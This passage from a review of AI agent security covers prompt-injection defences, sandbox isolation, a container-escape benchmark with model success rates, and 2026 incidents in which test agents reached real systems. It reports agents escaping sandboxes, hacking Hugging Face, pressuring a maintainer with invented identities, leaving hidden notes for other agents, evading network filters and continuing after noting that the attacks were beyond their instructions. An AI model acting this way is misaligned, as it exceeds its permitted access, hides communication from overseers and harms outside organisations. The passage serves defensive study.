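To test PACE, Li and colleagues used a model to rewrite each attack based on how the agent and the defence had responded, with up to 50 attempts per case. The attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for PACE's failure rate runs from 0% to 11.4%.

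All 30 of those cases required an action that the user had not authorised, which PACE should block. Li and colleagues compared the actions needed for all 629 attack pairs with the users' authority, and 375 pairs failed this check. The other 254, about 40%, passed. PACE's remaining checks might stop some of those 254 pairs, but the adaptive search didn't try any of them.

### When the permitted action is the harmful one

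An attacker facing a well-enforced policy has good reason to look for ways to do harm using only the actions it allows. *Only What You've Signed up For* concedes that an attacker who knows a fixed policy could still steer the agent among those actions.

*ToolFence* (2026) divides AgentDojo's attacks by whether they need a tool that the user's task doesn't. It counts 524 that do and 85 that misuse a tool the task already needs, for example by changing a payment's recipient. Blocking unneeded tools can stop the first group, but stopping the second requires checking the arguments. Because the first group is about six times as large, a system that ignored arguments could still get a good overall score.

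Progent's tests left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues considered these attacks unrealistic because an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it, and a person would be fooled too. That is a fair reason not to blame Progent for them, but a user who gets the wrong hotel is still worse off. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao included both attacks in their comparison.

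Checking an argument's source is also difficult when the user wants the agent to act on outside text. If a user says "pay the invoice in this email", the recipient appears only in the email. AgentCap will refuse the payment if the policy treats the email as untrusted. If the policy trusts it, anyone who can send a convincing invoice can choose the recipient. The runtime could ask the user to confirm the account number, but the user would then have to answer more prompts. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

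Vague requests make the problem worse because they leave more decisions to the agent. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the tasks that left most to the agent, compared with 13.9% on fully specified ones. If the user names the recipient and the amount, the runtime can check the call against them. It has very little to check against if the user says "Deal with my bills", and a policy broad enough to complete that task will also permit many payments the user would not have wanted.

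## Experiments: whether models break out of sandboxes

AgentCap, PACE and PORTICO check whether an action may run, but the sandbox has to contain the action once it runs. If code breaks out onto the host machine, the operator's limits on files, credentials and network destinations no longer apply, and the code can access whatever the host has. Even a runtime that always sends "run_tests" to the correct container can expose the host's cloud credentials if the container is too weak to hold the code inside it.

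### What code inside a sandbox can attack

Sandboxes differ most in which kernel handles the code's system calls. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. Its design gives every agent job its own virtual machine. Code in a container can also look for flaws in the container runtime, the program that sets up containers, or for settings that give it too much access.

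gVisor puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. An attacker usually has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that gVisor can reach. Intercepting system calls slows programs down.

Code that takes over a microVM's own kernel still cannot escape without a flaw in the hypervisor, which keeps virtual machines apart, or in the program that emulates the machine's hardware. Amazon's Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less to attack, and starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds or less.

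| Isolation | Which kernel handles the code's requests | What an attacker usually has to break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host's kernel, the container runtime, or a loose setting |
| Container behind gVisor | gVisor's substitute | gVisor, then the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own | The hypervisor or the imitated hardware |

Bad settings can cancel these differences. If an operator gives a microVM write access to a sensitive host folder, the code inside can change the files there without breaking out of the microVM.

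According to InfoQ (2026), Google's agent sandbox uses gVisor, Microsoft's equivalent uses virtual machines, and AWS Lambda MicroVMs use Firecracker. InfoQ lists Cloudflare's sandboxes as containers, but Cloudflare offers microVMs for Managed Agents, so customers need to check which kind a product uses.

More protection also means more code that has to work. In October 2026 AWS released a preview of Strands Box, which puts an agent in a macOS process sandbox and sends its commands, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the checkpoints share one history, so a rule can block web requests after any program has read a folder of customer data. This is close to the session marking that ADEPT inspired. But Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the checkpoints include complex interpreters and that "bugs could mean bypassed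 policy". Anderson wanted the checking mechanism to be small for this reason.

### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

On 9 November 2026, AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which let customers who already run containers use microVMs. Many of these customers use Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines and groups them into pods. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) explains that an operator adds one field to a pod's specification, and the pod then runs in its own Firecracker microVM with a separate kernel. AWS doesn't charge extra for this.

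*AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) describes the service's two modes. The first assumes that the machine's operator can be trusted but the code in the container can't. The second also protects the code's memory from the operator. In that mode, AWS's key service can withhold decryption keys until the sandbox proves exactly which code it is running.

InfoQ lists three hardware drawbacks: no direct access to graphics processors, a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the computing power on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. The first rules out agents that train or run models on a graphics processor inside the sandbox.

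The operator writes the field before the agent starts, so the design fits the selection rule as long as the agent can't edit the specification or create its own pods. Pods without the field run as ordinary containers, so a cluster that fails closed would refuse to use them for agent work.

Cross writes that the hardware boundary holds "regardless of what the model produces", which is a design claim, not a test result. AWS describes the underlying Nitro hypervisor as deliberately minimised, and in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* Saidi describes its formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Such a proof wouldn't cover mistakes in a customer's settings. Nitro Sandboxes also don't restrict outgoing traffic, so Cross advises customers to add network rules.

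### A benchmark for escaping containers

Large providers often use microVMs or gVisor, but many open-source agents and tools on developers' own machines still rely on ordinary Docker containers. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can escape such containers that have a known weakness. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

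Each test starts a virtual machine and, inside it, a container with one planted weakness. A file on the virtual machine's disk, outside the container, holds a secret text. The model gets a shell in the container, usually with full administrator rights there. The prompt describes the task as escaping the container for authorised security research, but doesn't name the weakness. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact secret.

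A model that escapes the container is still inside a virtual machine, which isolates it from the computer running the experiment. The researchers built this outer layer with no known vulnerabilities, but during development models found four unplanned escape routes. Two used publicly known default credentials to log in to the virtual machine, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. The researchers closed these routes by changing the login settings and removing kernel features and privileges that the tests didn't need. Specialists who chose the weaknesses for the tests still missed others, so an operator who checks a container against a list of known problems can easily miss some too.

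The 18 tasks cover three layers:

- **Orchestration**, the software that manages containers across machines, has four tasks. They include accounts with too many permissions and management tools with known flaws.
- **The container runtime** has eight. Most give the container excessive privileges or access to the host's folders or controls, and two use known flaws in the runtime itself.
- **The kernel** has six, which include known kernel flaws and a container that can see the host's processes.

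A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and two others rated them independently. Their ratings mostly agreed and never differed by more than two points.

### Success by difficulty and by layer

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. After publication they added four newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens. The table shows the success rates of two models from each group.

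| Difficulty and expert's estimated time | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: under 10 minutes | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2: 10 to 30 minutes | 3 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3: 30 minutes to 2 hours | 7 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4: 30 minutes to 1 hour | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5: 1 to 2 hours | 3 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
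| All tasks | 18 | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its main text differs slightly for the older models and reports no successes at difficulty 5.

The six easiest tasks matter most to an ordinary operator. Each relies on a bad setting rather than a software flaw, so installing updates would not have prevented these escapes. Such settings occur in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. Smaller models did much worse overall (Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and GPT-5 nano in 10%), but even they escaped from some of the misconfigured containers.

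Human difficulty ratings predicted the models' results less well at the top of the scale. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did better at difficulty 5 than at difficulty 4. With only two tasks at difficulty 4, this could be an accident of which tasks the researchers chose. Both are orchestration tasks, though, and that layer was the hardest for the strong models. Averaging the published task results by layer gives:

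| Layer | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 25% | 30% | 65% |
| Container runtime | 75% | 78% | 93% |
| Kernel | 37% | 70% | 87% |

The runtime layer looks easiest partly because it contains all three tasks at difficulty 1.

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 at least once, so the public benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. Some of the gap may come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer models. In the first round of tests, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Many of those attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to let an agent keep trying.

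When the researchers told the models which weakness to look for, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5's results hardly changed. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page could include the same kind of hint.

In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview broke its sandbox while attacking it and could do nothing more. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in a real deployment it would attract attention and stop the agent. But about a quarter of the newer models' crashes took down the whole virtual machine, which on a shared host would also stop everyone else's containers. If each agent had its own microVM, a kernel crash in one would normally affect only that agent.

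### From a success rate to the risk of escape

The 84% success rate applies to containers with planted weaknesses, so the share of deployed containers that Mythos Preview would escape from also depends on how many have similar weaknesses. If a share *q* of deployed containers have one, and a model escapes from a share *s* of those, then these weaknesses lead to escapes from a share *q* × *s* of all deployed containers. For example, if a company runs 1,000 containers and 20 have a dangerous setting, a model with *s* = 100% could escape from those 20, or 2% of the total.

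The benchmark measures *s* but not *q*. For a correctly patched and configured container, *q* is zero because none of these 18 routes exists. The remaining danger comes from unpublished flaws, which Marchand and colleagues deliberately excluded because a test needs a fixed set of problems with known solutions. Published flaws may also be easier for a model to exploit because its training data could include descriptions of them.

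A model's failure to escape is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from 0% to 43%. The model may also have stopped trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it gave up before using all its tokens. The researchers suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. But its transcripts also contain many refusals, so some of the difference could be due to unwillingness, which a different prompt might overcome.

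The conditions were unrealistic. Escape was easier than from a well-guarded system because nobody was watching for intruders and the models had no need to hide. But the agents were also simple and had no search tool or long-term memory, which made escape harder.

None of the tests measured gVisor or microVMs. The secret was on the virtual machine's own disk, so the models did not need to escape the virtual machine to read it, and escapes through the hypervisor were out of scope. The case for stronger isolation therefore rests on its design. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

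A microVM would probably help most against the kernel flaws, since code that exploited one would control only its own virtual machine. It would do little about an account with too many permissions over a Kubernetes cluster, because code inside the microVM could still use that account over the network. Operators who move to microVMs still have to review their settings.

### Runs with the internet left open

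In July 2026, AISI ran a test in which nobody asked the agents to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to test the models' full capabilities.

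In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

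The ratio of 10 to 122, or 8%, is a poor estimate of how often agents behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because another agent left accounts and public instructions that later agents found and used.

These results measure how agents used access they already had. The environment's network list *N* included the open internet, and the agents contacted destinations on it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, so a stronger kernel boundary would not have changed the results. AISI adds that no agent tried to break out. This is weak evidence that the sandbox was strong, because an agent with an open internet connection had little reason to look for another way out.

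AISI attributes the behavior to the agents trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but other agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed. The prompts did not specifically forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, and AISI can't yet tell when an agent understood that its targets were real. Agents with working filters and clear prohibitions might therefore behave differently.

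The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding checks that each task is solvable as written and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also adding the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations.

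A read-only rule for GitHub, like OpenShell's, would have stopped the agent from proposing its malicious code there and still let the agents fetch their tools. A list of permitted domains would not be enough, because many of the tools an agent might want are also on GitHub.

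## Incident reports: agents that reached real systems in 2026

AISI's agents had internet access because AISI gave it to them. In other cases from 2026, agents attacked real organisations from environments that their operators meant to keep offline. For each case, it matters which boundary failed and who set it. People may have configured the wrong environment, a service the operator allowed may have let the agent reach more than intended, or a flaw may have let code escape its sandbox. One incident can involve all three.

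### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to see how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package proxy that OpenAI hosted.

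The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it contact outside addresses for them. They then inferred that the answers to their tasks might be on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login tokens that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

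The sandbox also failed, but that mattered less. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. It got online only through Artifactory. Agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet the same way as early as 26 May, and OpenAI mentions no sandbox escape in its account of those runs. Even a perfect sandbox would probably have let agents reach the internet if it were attached to the same proxy.

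A clearer isolation failure came on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get from an Artifactory container onto its host, then took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face breach, although it set off the alert that led to the discovery. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) points out that the flaw was already weeks old and that OpenAI had rebuilt the Artifactory server earlier in July without patching it.

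OpenAI's staff had also made choices that helped the agents. Many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so agents in separate containers could leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. Over time the notes became a message board, where agents shared techniques and stolen credentials. The test's difficulty also pushed agents towards the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

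At Hugging Face, the damage depended on which credential an agent found. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary cloud credentials from a server's metadata, as researchers had done in AgentCore. Those credentials let it look up that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent used a different token from a compromised server to read a secret from the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. That secret revealed about 54 further destinations. Limiting a role's permissions gives little protection if a more powerful credential is available from the same machine.

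The agents also ran code through an application hosted by the cloud company Modal. Willison (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, as saying that a customer had published an endpoint where anyone on the internet could run code in its sandboxes. Bubna said that Modal's own isolation held. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped the agents from using the open endpoint.

### Warnings, and a repair that lasted two days

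OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

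The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and the staff who investigated found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. The rebuilt server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached an outside website through it.

The repair closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others. Restricting what Artifactory itself could contact, as GitLab advises, would have limited the damage from those routes too.

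GitLab, writing before OpenAI published its full report, described an agent that escaped in an hour, but the later chronology shows weeks of probing. OpenAI had also trained the research model partly while its agents had the message board and internet access through Artifactory. A defender who plans for a sudden one-hour attack may overlook how much the agents had learned beforehand.

After discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped the test, cut off outbound traffic from the research containers, removed Artifactory from that environment and required every workload there to use a microVM. Its longer-term design has two separate layers of network isolation for risky workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. The design also prevents workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

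OpenAI is also expanding automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI missed the attack at the time, and is judging the monitor in hindsight, on behaviour it now knows to look for. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received an alert in June and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, which addresses that problem more directly, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

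### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards.

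Anthropic attributes this incident to people misconfiguring the environment. The models attacked systems without permission, but they didn't have to bypass a barrier to get online. "Misconfiguration" could mean that someone entered a wrong setting or that each company expected the other to block the connection. Testers could catch either mistake beforehand by having an ordinary program inside the environment try to contact an outside address. This check would not have caught the Artifactory route, because the direct connection there was blocked.

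ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned changes to containment, monitoring and its models, and new rules for third-party testers. The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The rules for testers address the cause most directly, provided they make one named party responsible for checking the network before a run begins.

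### Cases with less evidence

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson doesn't describe the boundary that failed in either case, and readers can't infer it from the word "escaped", because journalists use it both for code that breaks out of a sandbox and for an agent that finds an open connection.

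OpenAI had another failure after it began its repairs. Green writes that the company paused training runs of its latest internal model in September because an agent had used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. The Press Trust of India dates the event to 20 September and reports that the agent had got past DNS filtering. It's unclear whether the filter had a flaw or its rules were too loose. Researchers had shown the same kind of channel in AgentCore months earlier. None of the four network repairs in OpenAI's August report specifically mentions DNS lookups, although a general ban on unapproved destinations should cover them.

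| Incident | How the agents got online | Who had set that boundary | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Through an allowed package proxy; sandbox flaws gave further access inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether control of the virtual machine made the proxy easier to exploit |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Through a connection that people had left open by mistake | A third-party tester | Who was responsible for checking it |
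| Google and Meta, summer | Unknown | Unknown | Whether any isolation failed |
| OpenAI training run, September | Through DNS, past a filter | OpenAI | Whether the filter was faulty or badly configured |

The list is probably incomplete. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Their estimate is a guess about events nobody recorded, but Green notes that outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

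### When the runtime makes the wrong choice

These incidents raise a serious objection to having the runtime choose the environment. OpenAI's staff and systems, not its models, decided which container each run used and which services it could contact. In Anthropic's case, a tester had configured the environment. As far as the published accounts show, both setups met the selection rule, because no argument supplied by the model determined where its actions ran. The agents still reached real companies. The rule determines who chooses the environment but doesn't prevent that person from making a mistake.

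An operator's wrong choice also affects more runs than an agent's. Suppose 1,000 runs need an offline environment. If each agent chose its own environment and independently picked an online one 1% of the time, about ten runs would be online, and the chance that all 1,000 stayed offline would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If one person chose the environment for every run with the same 1% chance of error, there would be a 99% chance that all the runs were offline and a 1% chance that all were online. The expected number of online runs is ten in both cases.

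The fixed setting is still better because someone can test it once before any agent starts, and one correction fixes every later run. That advantage disappears if nobody tests it. It is also weaker for an error like OpenAI's, which was in what the package proxy could do. A reviewer who checked the containers' settings would have found the internet blocked and the proxy on the approved list.

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Operators' configuration errors can therefore do more damage each year even if they don't become more frequent.

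### Green's worry about agents that pass on instructions

In his essay, Green, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, makes an argument about separate sandboxes that share a service. OpenAI's agents ran in isolated containers, but they could leave instructions for each other in a package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. A worm made of text would need a message that takes over an agent and an agent that carries the message to others. In his scenario, email, Slack or shared documents would replace the package cache, and personal agents belonging to different people would replace the training runs. He cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment team that models will spread self-copying prompt injections, but adds that nobody has yet seen one in the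 wild.

The July incident supports only part of this argument. It shows that agents in separate sandboxes can find a shared channel and influence each other. But those agents came from one company and were working on similar tasks, so a note from another agent was often useful to them. A stranger's personal agent would have less reason to follow such a note, unless the note was an ordinary prompt injection, which works without a shared goal.

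Deployed agents also have protections that OpenAI's test lacked. In an evaluation OpenAI created after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the production ChatGPT runtime and system prompt. This is encouraging, but the evaluation didn't measure how often a model obeys or forwards a message, which is Green's concern.

Agents in two sandboxes can exchange messages if both sandboxes can write to and read from the same service. Filtering what agents write there is a poor defence. After OpenAI restricted the rebuilt Artifactory, agents put their messages in folder names. Giving agents read-only access, or giving each run its own copy of the service, removes the obvious places to write. Neither measure helps with email or shared documents, because agents are given those tools to write to other people.

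### The case for several limits

Some security specialists think isolation alone was never going to be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded from experiments with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gives the agent more software to attack. The tester's conclusion goes further than the container benchmark, which left out virtual machines. But a short quotation about one setup is weak evidence about a stripped-down microVM such as Firecracker.

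CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, argues that an agent in a working sandbox still needs authorisation, meaning limits on what it may do with the resources it can reach. In its example, an agent that handled gym reservations had permission to call a particular endpoint, but nothing limited whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants every action tied to a particular person, resource and condition.

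Docker's *17,600 Actions* also recommends limiting sequences of actions, because an agent can drift from its task over thousands of steps that each look plausible. It recommends explicit authorisation for external and destructive actions, but not for every action. Docker sells sandboxes, but here it argues for controls beyond them.

OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", so each goal needs several controls that work independently. If two controls each fail 10% of the time and the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time, but if one flaw can defeat both, they may fail together as often as 10% of the time. One flaw in Artifactory was enough to get past both OpenAI's containers and its network block, because the containers could reach Artifactory and Artifactory could reach the internet.

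Layers of defence also weaken over time. OpenAI warns that gaps appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, and it plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously to find them. That should catch mistakes sooner than an annual review, but it also puts more capable attacking agents into the environment they are testing.

### What the US government's guide recommends

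On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary advice for organisations that train or test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the government's preferred term, for such systems. Its main recommendations on containment are to:

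- give agents only the access that their tasks need;
- use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible;
- confine communication between agents to intended channels, and look for unauthorised ones across internal as well as external systems;
- limit network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway;
- build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly;
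- expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.

The advice on communication fits the Hugging Face incident best, because a search for shared places where agents could write might have found the message board in May. The allowlist would have helped less, because OpenAI's containers already had to use an internal proxy for packages, and a monitored gateway is also a service that an agent can attack.

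The agencies also recommend telling agents clearly what they may and may not do. This takes little effort and may prevent mistakes about whether a target is real, but it can't replace a technical limit. GitLab reports that one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its instructions and then continued.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators check that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day after it rebuilt Artifactory. Testers who seriously tried to break out of the rebuilt environment before the restart might have found the new route before the agents did. The agencies recommend such attacks by both people and AI systems, but with AI only where actions outside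 the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

Johnson notes that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies did almost exactly that because they had too much data for people to read. The advice is sound but will be expensive to follow. A cheaper measure in the guide is to plant canaries, markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

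The agencies count an action as a "control incident" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. An agent that exploits its operator's misconfiguration can therefore still cause a control incident. An action that results from a prompt injection doesn't count, because an adversary directed it. The definition leaves unclear whether an action counts if it was prompted by a note from another of the operator's own agents, and many of OpenAI's agents were reading such notes.

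*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the NIST guide leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guide advises operators to coordinate with affected parties, but following it is voluntary. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its agents.
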